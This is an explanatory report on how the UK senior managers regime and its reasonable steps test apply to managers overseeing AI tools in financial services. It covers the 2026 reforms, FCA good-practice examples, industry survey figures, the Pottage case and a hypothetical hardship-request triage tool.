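# Reasonable steps for senior managers who oversee AI tools in UK financial services

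## The senior managers regime and how AI tools come under it

The senior managers regime is the part of UK financial regulation that makes named individuals accountable for particular areas of a bank, insurer, lender or investment firm. A senior manager is someone a UK financial regulator has approved to hold a senior management function, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or chief operations officer. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, and that person did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulators can act against the individual as well as the firm. The regime has no rules specific to AI, but it applies to AI tools because firms have begun using them for work for which a senior manager is already accountable, such as assessing loan applications or replying to customers in difficulty.

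### The regulators and the regime

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime. The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA supervises the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms, which roughly means whether they hold enough capital and control their risks well enough to survive. A bank answers to both regulators and is called a "dual-regulated" firm, while a consumer credit company answers only to the FCA.

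The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. The government had to rescue several large British banks, and hardly any of the people who had run them faced a regulatory penalty. In 2012, after it emerged that traders had manipulated the LIBOR benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. The commission concluded in June 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by saying that they had not known what was going on, or that a committee had taken the decision. Managers who oversee AI tools could similarly say that they did not understand the model, or that the firm's AI committee had approved it. Parliament responded with the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which made firms set out in writing, in advance, who is responsible for what. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other authorised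 firms since December 2019.

The regime's full name is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* sets out its three parts. Under the senior managers regime proper, the regulator must approve people before they take up the most senior roles. Under the certification regime, the firm itself must confirm every year that staff who could cause significant harm are fit and proper for their jobs. The conduct rules set basic standards of behaviour for almost everyone who works in the firm, with extra rules for senior managers on control, compliance, delegation and disclosure.

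Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. Banks, insurers and the largest of the other firms also keep a map that shows how the statements fit together. A supervisor who wants to know which senior manager is responsible for an AI tool would naturally start with these documents. The answer may still be unclear, because most of them describe business lines and functions, and a single tool can serve several.

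### The reforms of 2026

The regime is being overhauled. A first set of changes, mostly to administrative requirements, took effect on 24 April 2026. On 22 October the FCA and PRA opened consultations on a second, larger set, which they expect to save firms around £2 billion over ten years. The main proposal is to abolish the certification regime. *FCA SMCR Review* (2026), by the law firm Travers Smith, notes that the FCA has also suggested a new name, the "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime".

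Some of the proposals would affect who answers for an AI tool. According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), the regulators would remove two catch-all functions, SMF18 and SMF22. SMF18 covers the executive with overall responsibility for an area that no other senior manager holds. If that executive now answers for an AI tool, the firm would have to reassign the responsibility. For several other posts, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee, firms would only have to notify the regulator, not seek its approval. Firms would also no longer have to submit updated statements of responsibilities on an ongoing basis, according to Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026). The regulators' copies could then fall out of date, and the firm's own records would matter more as evidence.

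Senior managers would still be individually accountable. A&O Shearman point out that even those who would no longer need approval would remain subject to the conduct rules and the duty of responsibility, the statutory rule that contains the reasonable steps test.

Much of this depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would take many detailed requirements of the regime out of statute and let the regulators set them in their own rules. Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) stresses that the Bill gives the FCA the power to lay down the new regime but does not lay it down itself. The Bill began in the House of Lords in May 2026 and reached the Commons in September. It was still there on 27 November, apparently at committee stage, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). Replies to the consultations are due by 22 January 2027. According to Travers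 Smith, the FCA plans to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring the changes into force about six months later, provided the Bill has become law. The existing regime therefore still applies to a manager who deploys a tool this winter.

### Existing rules, applied to AI

The UK has no AI-specific financial rules, and the regulators are not proposing any. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of existing powers. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, had described the approach in a July press release as "relying on the Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime". Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) calls this a "mid-Atlantic" position, less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act and arguably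 less hands-off than the United States.

The Consumer Duty and SS1/23 are often discussed alongside the senior managers regime. The Consumer Duty is a set of FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. SS1/23 sets out the PRA's principles for managing model risk, which is the risk of loss or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard observes that SS1/23 pre-dates the widespread use of generative AI, which produces text or images, and does not explicitly address all of its risks.

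Firms seem fairly content with this. *Summary of AI roundtables* (Bank of England, 2026) reports that most participants at three roundtables the Bank held in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI rules or guidance, and that several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. The participants came from regulated firms, which have their own reasons to prefer flexible principles, but several of them thought that traditional ways of validating models could not last as generative AI spread. The Treasury Committee, by contrast, accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's deputy governor Breeden rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

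Firms have not asked for a legal definition of AI either. The Bank of England's *FS2/23*, which summarises 54 responses to an earlier discussion paper, records the view that a regulatory definition would not be useful, partly because the technology changes so quickly. Respondents instead suggested "live" guidance with examples of best practice that the regulators would update periodically, and the FCA has now produced something close to that.

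### The FCA's October 2026 examples

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), subtitled "good practice and areas for improvement", on 19 October 2026. It follows a Treasury Committee recommendation that the FCA agreed in March to take up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA's examples are for regulated firms that develop, deploy, buy or use AI in connection with regulated activities, consumer journeys, operations or governance. They cover tools that a firm built, bought, found embedded in another system or gave to staff to support their decisions. A firm therefore cannot treat an AI feature that arrived in a software update as out of scope.

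The FCA drew on its supervisory work and on discussions with firms, consumer bodies, technology providers and academics. It also ran an online survey in the second quarter of 2026 and used lessons from its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems with the regulator's support. The result is 20 brief case studies under three headings: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The governance section includes a passage on senior managers and reasonable steps.

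The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* describes a case study in which a firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that another firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints and, before the new wording went live, tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Some firms, however, had deployed tools before deciding who governed them, so there was no clear route for escalating risks when they emerged.

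The FCA states that the examples create no new requirements and calls them "illustrative, non-exhaustive". They are not a checklist, and a firm does not break a rule merely by departing from one of them. They come from firms that the FCA happened to supervise, test or talk to, so they are poor evidence of how common any practice is.

The examples carry more weight in practice. Mondaq reads their publication as a strong sign that AI is rising up the supervisory agenda, and Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says it shows the questions that supervisors are likely to ask. That seems right, since a manager who ignored a published FCA warning would find it awkward to explain why. The FCA has said that it will update the examples as the technology evolves, and its page already carries a modification date of 1 December 2026, so anyone who relies on them would do well to keep a copy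 of the version they read.

### How much AI firms use, and how they oversee it

On 26 October, a week after the examples, the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Of the 196 respondents, 86% were using AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings are based on those 105.

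Among the 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, tools that take actions as well as producing text or scores, and a further 14% planned to within a year. (Some summaries attach the 80% to all survey respondents, which overstates what the regulators know.) The word "agent" covers a wide range here. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown, in which a firm could evidently report more than one level:

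| What the agents do | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. Firms were also wary of putting agents in front of customers. About 16% used them for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% expected to let agents make trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the year.

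The surveyed firms reported stronger oversight of AI tools before launch than after it. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum. Human approval, review before deployment and checks on vendors were all common. But DIGIT report that ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews and tests for data leaks were each in place at only around half of firms. For a senior manager this is the most uncomfortable finding in the survey, because reasonable steps include steps to stop a breach from continuing, and a firm that does not monitor a tool may not know that a breach has begun.

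Bought-in tools make the problem harder. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. For systems they had developed themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and then to 86%. AI use has surely grown, but the size of the increase is less certain because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that the 2024 survey covered 118 firms, so part of the rise to 86% may reflect who answered. Comparisons are less reliable still for generative AI. It made up 56% of systems in 2026, but the 17% that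 people compare this with, from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), is the share of use cases that ran on foundation models, which is a different measure. Both surveys describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

### An example: sorting hardship requests

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 hardship requests a week from borrowers who have missed a payment or expect to miss one. They want a payment break, smaller instalments or just someone to talk to. Staff used to read every request, but the lender has now bought a tool from an outside vendor. The tool is built on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can classify and write text. It processes each message and sends some to staff trained to help people in financial difficulty. The rest go down an automated route, where the borrower gets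 a standard set of options. The chief operations officer is the senior manager whose statement of responsibilities covers customer operations.

The tool is ordinary by the standards of the survey. It comes from a third party and acts within predefined rules without a person approving each decision. It does not formally grant or refuse anything, but in practice it determines which borrowers reach a trained person, and for some of them that matters most. The Consumer Duty applies because the borrowers are retail customers. SS1/23 also applies if the lender is a bank covered by that PRA statement.

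Suppose a borrower writes that she will be a little short this month because her husband has died. A tool that processes only the first half of the sentence will classify it as a routine request for a few weeks' grace. If the tool handles 10,000 messages a week and makes this kind of mistake in 1% of them, it will misdirect 100 people a week, or about 5,200 a year. Trained staff will not notice, because those messages never reach them.

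## What the law means by reasonable steps

Sections 66A and 66B of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the main statute on UK financial regulation, set the test for when a senior manager is liable for a firm's breach. Section 66A governs action by the FCA and section 66B action by the PRA, in almost the same words. Under either, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the senior manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. The fact that the tool misdirects 100 people a week is therefore not enough on its own to make the lender's chief operations officer liable.

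Failing in this duty of responsibility is one of three ways a senior manager can be guilty of misconduct. The others are breaking a conduct rule and being "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach, which roughly means taking part in it with knowledge of the facts. The duty and the conduct rules matter most for a manager who oversees an AI tool, since few managers will have knowingly taken part in a breach caused by a tool.

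### What a regulator must show

The firm must have broken a "relevant requirement", which means a requirement under the Act, including the FCA's and PRA's own rules, or under some other financial legislation that the Treasury has specified. This does not cover every law that a firm might break by using an AI tool. For example, a firm whose credit model discriminated unlawfully by race would breach the Equality Act, which is not a relevant requirement. The duty would apply only if the same conduct also broke a financial rule such as the Consumer Duty, which it probably would.

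The firm may well have settled with the regulator and accepted that it broke the rules, but the manager can still dispute the breach. Under the FCA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties manual* (DEPP, 2023), a finding by the FCA's decisions committee, a court or a tribunal does not bind a senior manager who was not a party to it. This matters because a firm has commercial reasons to settle, which the manager does not share.

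The manager must also have been responsible, at the time, for managing "any" of the activities in which the breach occurred, but need not have been solely responsible. The FCA starts with the statement of responsibilities and the firm's responsibilities map, but it also looks at how the firm divided the work in practice, using minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts. Before the regime began, CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) predicted that clear statements would make it difficult for managers to deny responsibility, so cases would depend on whether they had taken reasonable steps. That is probably right for a business line with one obvious head, but less certain for an AI tool that several departments use.

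Under the FCA's guidance, a senior manager's steps are compared with what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that individual's position, with that individual's role and responsibilities, and in all the circumstances. The standard is objective, but it takes account of the particular job. A chief operations officer cannot ask for a lower standard because they know nothing about software, but they can point out that they had been in post for three weeks, or that the firm had given someone else the task of testing the tool.

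The Act refers to avoiding a breach "occurring (or continuing)", so the duty includes stopping a breach that has already begun. This matters for AI tools, which can repeat one error thousands of times before anyone notices. A manager who inherits a faulty tool in June is not responsible for its launch in March, but from June they must take reasonable steps to find the fault and stop it.

A regulator that has established misconduct must still be satisfied that action is appropriate in all the circumstances. It can impose a fine of whatever amount it considers appropriate, suspend the manager's approval or attach conditions to it for up to two years, limit how long the approval lasts, or publish a statement of the misconduct. For recent misconduct, it has six years to begin proceedings from when it knew of the misconduct or had information from which it could reasonably infer it. A manager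 who approves a tool in 2026 could therefore have to explain the decision well into the 2030s.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof is on the regulator, though Parliament originally chose the opposite. Under the "presumption of responsibility" in the 2013 Act, a senior manager whose area had broken a rule would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Mondaq's *Individual accountability* notes that Germany already had a similar mechanism and had used it successfully against executives. It also records the main objection, that the presumption would put people off senior jobs and that those who took them would want more pay or insurance for the risk.

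The government agreed in October 2015 to drop the presumption. Better Regulation's *Misconduct* (2016) reproduces the section of the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 that made this small change to the statute. Parliament added the failure to take reasonable steps to the list of things that make a manager guilty of misconduct, and removed the separate provision that let a manager avoid guilt by proving that they had taken such steps. The new wording took effect on 10 May 2016, two months after the regime started for banks and before either regulator had used the presumption.

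The difference is greatest when there is little evidence. Suppose nobody at the lender can find a record of why the firm approved the hardship tool. Under the presumption, the chief operations officer would have lost for lack of evidence. Now the FCA has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the officer failed to take a step that a competent manager would have taken. But competent managers usually leave some trace of important decisions, so the FCA could argue that the missing record is a sign that nobody took the step.

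### The factors the regulators weigh

DEPP gives a non-exhaustive list of 18 considerations that the FCA expects to take into account. The FCA does not rank or weight them. Most apply easily to AI tools, although the FCA wrote them with people and trading desks in mind.

Much of the list is about information. The FCA asks whether the manager took reasonable care in considering the information available and whether they reached a reasonable conclusion on which to act. It also considers what the manager knew or should have known of regulatory concerns about their area. The October 2026 examples are now a published statement of such concerns.

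The most detailed item concerns managers who fail to understand the activities they are responsible for. Examples include:

- failing to ensure adequate reporting, or to seek an adequate explanation of a problem when the manager is not an expert in the area
- failing to keep up an appropriate understanding of something they have delegated
- failing to obtain independent expert opinion where that would be appropriate
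- allowing the business to expand or restructure without reasonably assessing the risks
- monitoring highly profitable transactions or business practices inadequately.

The last of these presumably reflects experience with star traders whom nobody liked to question. An AI tool that halves the cost of handling hardship requests could also go unquestioned, because the people who would have to challenge it benefit from the saving.

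The FCA also considers whether the manager dealt with actual or suspected breaches promptly and appropriately, and whether they put adequate systems and controls in place, either personally or through a compliance department. On taking up a responsibility, the manager should assess the existing governance and risk arrangements. They should then monitor those arrangements where reasonable, which may include corroborating and challenging what they are told and considering its wider implications.

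A manager who takes part in a collective decision about their area should inform themselves of the relevant matters beforehand and contribute with reasonable care, skill and diligence. It must also have been reasonable to make the decision collectively. The PRA's equivalent guidance for banks is in *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), known as SS28/15. CMS Law-Now highlighted how the first version, issued in 2015, treated joint liability and each individual's contribution to a collective decision. If a senior manager said nothing while the AI committee discussed the hardship tool, the committee's approval would do little to protect them.

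Both regulators consider how much time a manager has had. When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) recently consulted on applying the senior manager conduct rules to interim appointees, most of those who commented asked for proportionality, and one said it was not reasonable to judge interim appointees by the same standard as permanent senior managers. The PRA replied in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that it already considers how long someone has been in the role and how quickly they could have acted. It still applied the rules to people who temporarily fill a vacancy without approval. These people appear to remain outside the duty of responsibility, because the Act defines a senior manager as someone with approval.

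### The conduct rules

Four conduct rules, numbered SC1 to SC4 in the FCA's *Code of Conduct (COCON)* (2024), apply specifically to senior managers. The first three require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively (SC1), that it complies with regulatory requirements and standards (SC2), and that they delegate to an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively (SC3). SC4 requires them to disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice.

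A regulator that relies on these rules must prove personal culpability, but not that the firm broke a requirement. The FCA defines personal culpability as behaviour that was either deliberate or below the standard that would be reasonable in all the circumstances. The PRA relied on one of these rules when it fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 IT migration. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* identifies the rule as SC2.

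Under the FCA's guidance on the four rules, *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules*, controls should match the risk, so a firm whose strategy takes it into high-risk areas needs tighter control and stronger monitoring. The sensible reading is that an AI tool's risk depends on what it does and whom it affects, so a tool that summarises internal meetings needs less control and monitoring than one that decides which bereaved borrowers speak to a person.

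The FCA's *Specific guidance on individual conduct rules* (2024) says that a manager is unlikely to be an expert in every aspect of a complex business but should understand the business sufficiently. A senior manager does not have to build the controls personally, unless that is part of their role, but should take reasonable steps to ensure that the business has procedures with well-defined steps for complying with the rules. If they learn of a possible breach, they may need to have someone investigate whether a system failed and why.

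The guidance on explanations is stricter. One of the FCA's examples of a breach of SC3 is "accepting implausible or unsatisfactory explanations from delegates without testing their accuracy". The delegate may be an outside contractor, so a software vendor could qualify. Suppose the vendor reports that the hardship tool misroutes one message in a thousand, but complaints from bereaved customers have doubled since the launch. The vendor's figure might still be right, since complaints can rise for other reasons. But the chief operations officer should not just forward it to the board. Someone at the lender needs to read a sample of the messages that went down the automated route. The example does not create a duty to test every plausible explanation.

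The need for expert advice also depends on the circumstances. The FCA says managers "may need to" obtain expert opinion on whether systems and procedures are adequate, and DEPP refers to independent opinion "where appropriate". The vendor's engineers know the tool best, but they are not independent. Once an independent review has recommended improvements, the manager should see that the firm carries out the reasonable ones in good time, unless there is a good reason not to. The FCA explicitly allows a cost-benefit analysis of these improvements. A manager could therefore reject an expensive retraining of the model in favour of a cheaper manual check, provided they had compared the two.

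SC4 applies even when the regulator has not asked for anything. If the chief operations officer learns that the tool has misdirected thousands of vulnerable customers, they should consider whether the FCA would expect to hear about it. A manager who is unsure whether a colleague is already dealing with the matter should find out. A decision not to report is easier to defend if it followed reasonable enquiry and analysis.

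### How the standard differs from its neighbours

The FCA's guidance on the conduct rules excludes strict liability, which is liability regardless of how careful a person was. The FCA says it will not discipline a senior manager "simply because a regulatory failure has occurred" in their area. It also says it will not hold managers vicariously liable, meaning liable for other people's acts, if they delegated and supervised appropriately. The statutory duty of responsibility has the same result, because the regulator must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

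A firm can be in breach without any one senior manager being culpable, because a serious failure can grow out of small decisions by many people, each of them defensible. For example, the compliance team might approve a sensible policy, the data team might follow it, and the vendor might meet its contract, while nobody notices that borrowers writing in Welsh always get the standard options.

The closest comparison is with ordinary negligence, which also measures conduct against that of a reasonable person in the same position. But a negligence claimant normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused their loss through carelessness. A regulator can act without an injured claimant, and sections 66A and 66B do not expressly require it to prove that the missing steps would have prevented the breach, although a competent manager would not be expected to take a step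 that had no prospect of working. Regulatory action also has a different purpose from a negligence claim. A fine on the chief operations officer does not compensate the widow whom the tool misdirected, and she would have to pursue the lender.

The Consumer Duty is mainly an obligation on the firm. It requires what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm, so it does not guarantee every customer a good outcome. A separate conduct rule requires individual staff whose work falls under the Duty to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A section of the FCA's *COCON Code of Conduct* (2026) explains how that rule works. Poor outcomes among bereaved borrowers would therefore be strong evidence about the lender's performance, but much weaker evidence about the chief operations officer's performance until the FCA had established what that person knew and did.

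### The bar on hindsight

The words "at that time" in DEPP protect managers from being judged with hindsight. When the FCA consulted on its guidance in 2016, it confirmed that it would not apply standards retrospectively. The BSA (2016), the trade association for building societies, supported this. It had seen very few examples of retrospective standards but considered them unfair in principle. The guidance on SC3 similarly acknowledges that managers have to use their judgement, which will sometimes prove wrong in hindsight. A manager whose judgement proves wrong is not in breach if they gave the matter due consideration before delegating it and reached a reasonable conclusion.

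Hindsight can distort a case in two ways. Knowing the outcome makes early warnings look more obvious than they were, and an investigator may judge an old decision by today's higher expectations. With AI, the second is probably the greater risk, because firms' ideas about how to test these tools have changed so quickly. A test that competent managers routinely demanded by late 2026 may have been unusual in 2024, so a manager who approved a tool without it in 2024 was not necessarily careless.

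This protects a past decision more than the continued use of a tool. If the lender approved its hardship tool in March 2026, the chief operations officer could not have followed the FCA's October examples at the time. But the tool is still processing 10,000 messages a week in December, and the duty extends to stopping a breach from continuing. Each new warning changes what a competent manager in that position would do next, and "should have known" means a manager cannot avoid this by not reading the warnings.

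The FCA also undertakes in DEPP not to act against a person for behaviour it considers in line with its guidance, or with other material published in support of its Handbook, that was current at the time. It is unclear whether the October examples count as such material. The FCA calls them illustrative, and a manager who copied one of the good examples could still have overlooked a risk specific to their own tool. A manager would be unwise to treat the examples as a safe harbour, but one who had followed a good example closely would at least have a respectable argument.

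### Pottage and the gap between a flawed system and a culpable manager

The best-known case on the standard is *John Pottage v The Financial Services Authority*, which the Upper Tribunal decided on 20 April 2012. The tribunal hears challenges to the regulators' decisions and considers the evidence afresh. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the FCA's predecessor. The case arose under an older regime, but the principle at issue, like SC2 today, required a manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business complied with regulatory requirements.

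John Pottage took over UBS's UK wealth management business in September 2006. Employees on one of its desks had been trading foreign exchange and precious metals without authority, across 39 customer accounts. According to RPC's *FSA's insistence on senior management responsibility tested before the Tribunal* (2011), the bank discovered this after an employee raised concerns, and the FSA later fined UBS £8 million for failures in its systems and controls. Pottage took no part in the trading.

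Other compliance problems surfaced during Pottage's first ten months. According to Comsure's *Tribunal overturns FSA decision to fine CEO*, Pottage ordered detailed investigations as they arose and began a comprehensive review of operational risks and controls in July 2007. The firm took remedial action after the investigations, and independent auditors confirmed that it had corrected the control problems.

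The FSA thought this was too slow and proposed a fine of £100,000. Law Gazette's *Financial services* reports the FSA's case that Pottage had not made an adequate initial assessment of the business and had not monitored it continuously afterwards. The FSA argued that if Pottage had done so, the serious flaws in governance and risk management and the need for a systematic overhaul would have become apparent sooner. It also alleged that Pottage had relied too readily on assurances from others and had not considered what a series of warning signs implied for the business as a whole.

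According to Comsure's *Upper Tribunal unanimously clears John Pottage of misconduct*, the Tribunal first found that there had been serious flaws at UBS, then considered separately whether Pottage was guilty of misconduct. The FSA lost on the second question. JD Supra's account emphasises that the Tribunal wanted clear evidence of what it was reasonable to expect of Pottage when he took up the job. The Tribunal also took into account that Pottage was not a risk expert and that it was not a chief executive's job to act as one, a point that recurs in the decision according to Comsure's *John Pottage V FSA and compliance obligations*.

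RPC's *Not so credible deterrence* reports that the Tribunal did not find Pottage's failure to start a systematic overhaul earlier to be "beyond the bounds of reasonableness". This suggests there can be more than one reasonable response to the same warning signs. To win, the FSA needed to show that no reasonable chief executive would have waited until July, not just that a better one would have started the review sooner. The Tribunal went further and held that the actions Pottage took before July "were reasonable steps", as quoted in City A.M.'s *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker*.

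In a case about an AI tool, the regulator therefore has to identify what this manager should have done, roughly when, and which signs should have prompted them to act. Proof that the tool was bad, or even that the controls around it were bad, is not enough on its own.

Pottage had the problems investigated and had outside confirmation that the firm had fixed them, so I would not read the case as permission to rely on whatever the experts say. A chief operations officer who owns the process that uses an AI tool is also closer to the detail than the chief executive of a large business. Although the FSA lost the case, under DEPP the FCA now expects a manager to assess an area when they take it over, monitor it, challenge the information they receive and consider its wider implications, which is close to what the FSA accused Pottage of failing to do.

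### A careful manager and a careless one

Suppose the chief operations officer has the hardship tool tested before launch on 2,000 old messages, including some that mention a death only in passing, and asks someone independent of the vendor to check the results. After the launch, trained staff reread a random 200 of the 8,000 messages that go down the automated route each week. Four months later the vendor changes the underlying model, and the tool begins to misdirect 100 bereaved borrowers a week. The weekly sample now contains two or three of these mistakes on average, and staff notice the pattern in the second week. The officer suspends the automated route the same day, has the lender contact everyone affected and tells the FCA.

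About 200 people have had a worse experience than they should have, and the lender may have breached the Consumer Duty. The officer was responsible for the activity, but it is difficult to name a step that a competent manager would have taken and this one did not. The FCA's best argument would probably be that the contract should have required the vendor to give notice before changing the model. That argument has some force if other managers in similar positions were by then insisting on such notice, but it looks like hindsight if hardly anyone was.

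Now suppose the officer approves the same tool after watching the vendor's presentation, without ordering tests or asking for reports. The tool happens to work well for a year and no borrower is harmed. The duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has broken a rule, but a firm can break a rule without harming anyone. The FCA requires firms to take reasonable care to establish and maintain appropriate systems and controls, and a lender that let an untested tool sort its most vulnerable customers may well have failed to do so. Even if the firm broke no rule, the FCA could rely on SC1 or SC2, because the officer took hardly any steps to control the business or ensure that it complied.

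The FCA would not necessarily act. It considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what loss or risk of loss it caused, and whether discipline would be proportionate. It might prefer to tell the lender to test the tool, or it might never learn of the omission. If the vendor then changed the model and the misdirection began, the original approval would be the same, but the FCA would have a breach, a group of injured customers and a manager who could not show that the tool had been tested.

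## Who is responsible for an AI tool, and when they may rely on others

The lender's chief operations officer is unlikely to be the only senior manager responsible for the hardship tool. The UK has no senior management function for AI, so responsibility for a tool depends on the work it does. This tool sorts borrowers' messages, which matters to several parts of the firm. Each responsible manager will also rely on other people, including the vendor's staff, for most of what they know about the tool.

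### Why there is no senior manager for AI

In the discussion paper that led to FS2/23, the Bank of England and FCA asked the industry whether they should create a "prescribed responsibility" for AI, which is a responsibility set by the regulators that a firm must allocate to a named senior manager. Most respondents opposed this. Several argued that firms use AI in too many ways for one person to answer for all of them, or that existing responsibilities already covered it. Many wanted the people who use a tool to stay accountable for it. Two predicted that the new responsibility would fall to the chief operations officer and overburden them. The minority in favour thought it would give someone an incentive to oversee AI, and two of them liked that the regulators would have a single contact.

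The regulators agreed with the majority, telling the Treasury Committee that they saw no need for a dedicated function, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, did not change this. A&O Shearman expects the senior managers regime to stay as it is, with some clarification for autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*).

The main advantage of this approach is that a head of lending cannot treat AI as somebody else's responsibility. The disadvantage is that it can be unclear how responsibilities are divided. Several respondents to the discussion paper asked who in a firm is accountable for an AI tool's results, and a 2026 briefing by Addleshaw Goddard notes that neither regulator has specified which function should be responsible for AI governance. A firm can still appoint a head of AI or set up a central committee, as some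 respondents recommended. But unless the head of AI is an approved senior manager, the duty of responsibility does not apply to them, and the senior managers whose areas use the tools remain accountable.

### How responsibility divides

According to the FCA's *AI Update* (April 2024), the chief operations officer (SMF24) is normally responsible for technology systems, and the chief risk officer (SMF4) for the overall management of risk controls. Banks, insurers and "enhanced" firms (the largest of those that only the FCA supervises) must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for every activity, business area and management function that no other senior management function covers. The FCA concludes that any use of AI in one of those areas falls within some senior manager's responsibilities.

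Smaller firms have no such requirement and often have no chief operations or chief risk function. For a consumer credit firm, the revenue threshold for enhanced status rose from £100 million to £130 million on 10 July 2026, according to TLT's *FCA finalises Phase 1 SM&CR reforms*. Below that threshold, the chief executive or another director would probably be responsible for the hardship tool. That person would still have a statement of responsibilities and be subject to the conduct rules.

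The FCA's October 2026 examples put more weight on the business heads. Mondaq reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. At a large lender, responsibility for the hardship tool might divide like this:

| Senior manager | What they answer for | What they need to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
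| Chief operations officer | The process for handling requests and the systems it uses | Whether messages go where they should, and who can stop the tool |
| Chief risk officer | The framework for assessing and controlling risk | Whether someone independent of the vendor and the operations team has assessed the tool |
| Head of consumer lending | How the lender treats borrowers who cannot pay | Which borrowers need to speak to a person, and whether they do |
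| Executive responsible for complaints | How the lender handles complaints and learns from them | Whether complaints suggest that the tool is misdirecting people |

Addleshaw Goddard think it unlikely that a senior manager could exclude their own responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of IT and risk. The head of lending would therefore probably remain responsible for the hardship tool, even though the technology department chose it and runs it. The tool could run all year without an outage and process every message within a second, and the technology department would correctly report that it was working, even if it was sending bereaved borrowers down the automated route. The technology staff would not know that this was wrong unless someone who understood the borrowers had told them which messages needed a person.

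This will not hold in every firm. If the statements of responsibilities made the chief operations officer responsible for the whole hardship process, including its results for borrowers, and the firm worked that way in practice, the head of lending could argue that they did not manage the activity in which the breach occurred. That defence would be respectable, but weaker if the head of lending had helped write the tool's instructions.

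Addleshaw Goddard also raise the case of a manager who approved a tool but was not responsible for its later performance. That responsibility would normally lie with whoever took over the tool, if anyone did. If a project director hands a tool to "the business" on launch day without naming a person, nobody is clearly responsible for it, and several managers may later have to explain why.

Firms should therefore keep an up-to-date written record of how they divide responsibility. The FCA now has guidance on when firms may split a prescribed responsibility between senior managers. According to TLT, firms can batch changes to statements of responsibilities and send them to the FCA every six months, but they must revise their own copies as soon as a significant change occurs. If the lender moves the hardship tool from one executive to another in January, it should amend both executives' statements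 that month. It should also record who tells whom when something goes wrong, since the complaints team may well notice a fault before the operations team does.

### Relying on other people

A chief operations officer cannot personally read 10,000 messages a week or test a language model, so they have to rely on others. Reliance is reasonable when the manager gives the work to someone competent, oversees it closely enough to know how it is going, and questions the results. The conduct rule on delegation, SC3, requires much the same.

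Suppose the chief operations officer asks the head of customer operations to run the hardship tool. This person may manage a call centre very well without knowing how to test a language model. They would need access to someone who does, enough time for the job and the authority to suspend the tool. The two managers should agree which results the chief operations officer will see and how often. When the head of customer operations reports that the tool is "performing well", the chief operations officer should ask which messages the team checked, who checked them and how the results compare with those of the staff who used to do the sorting.

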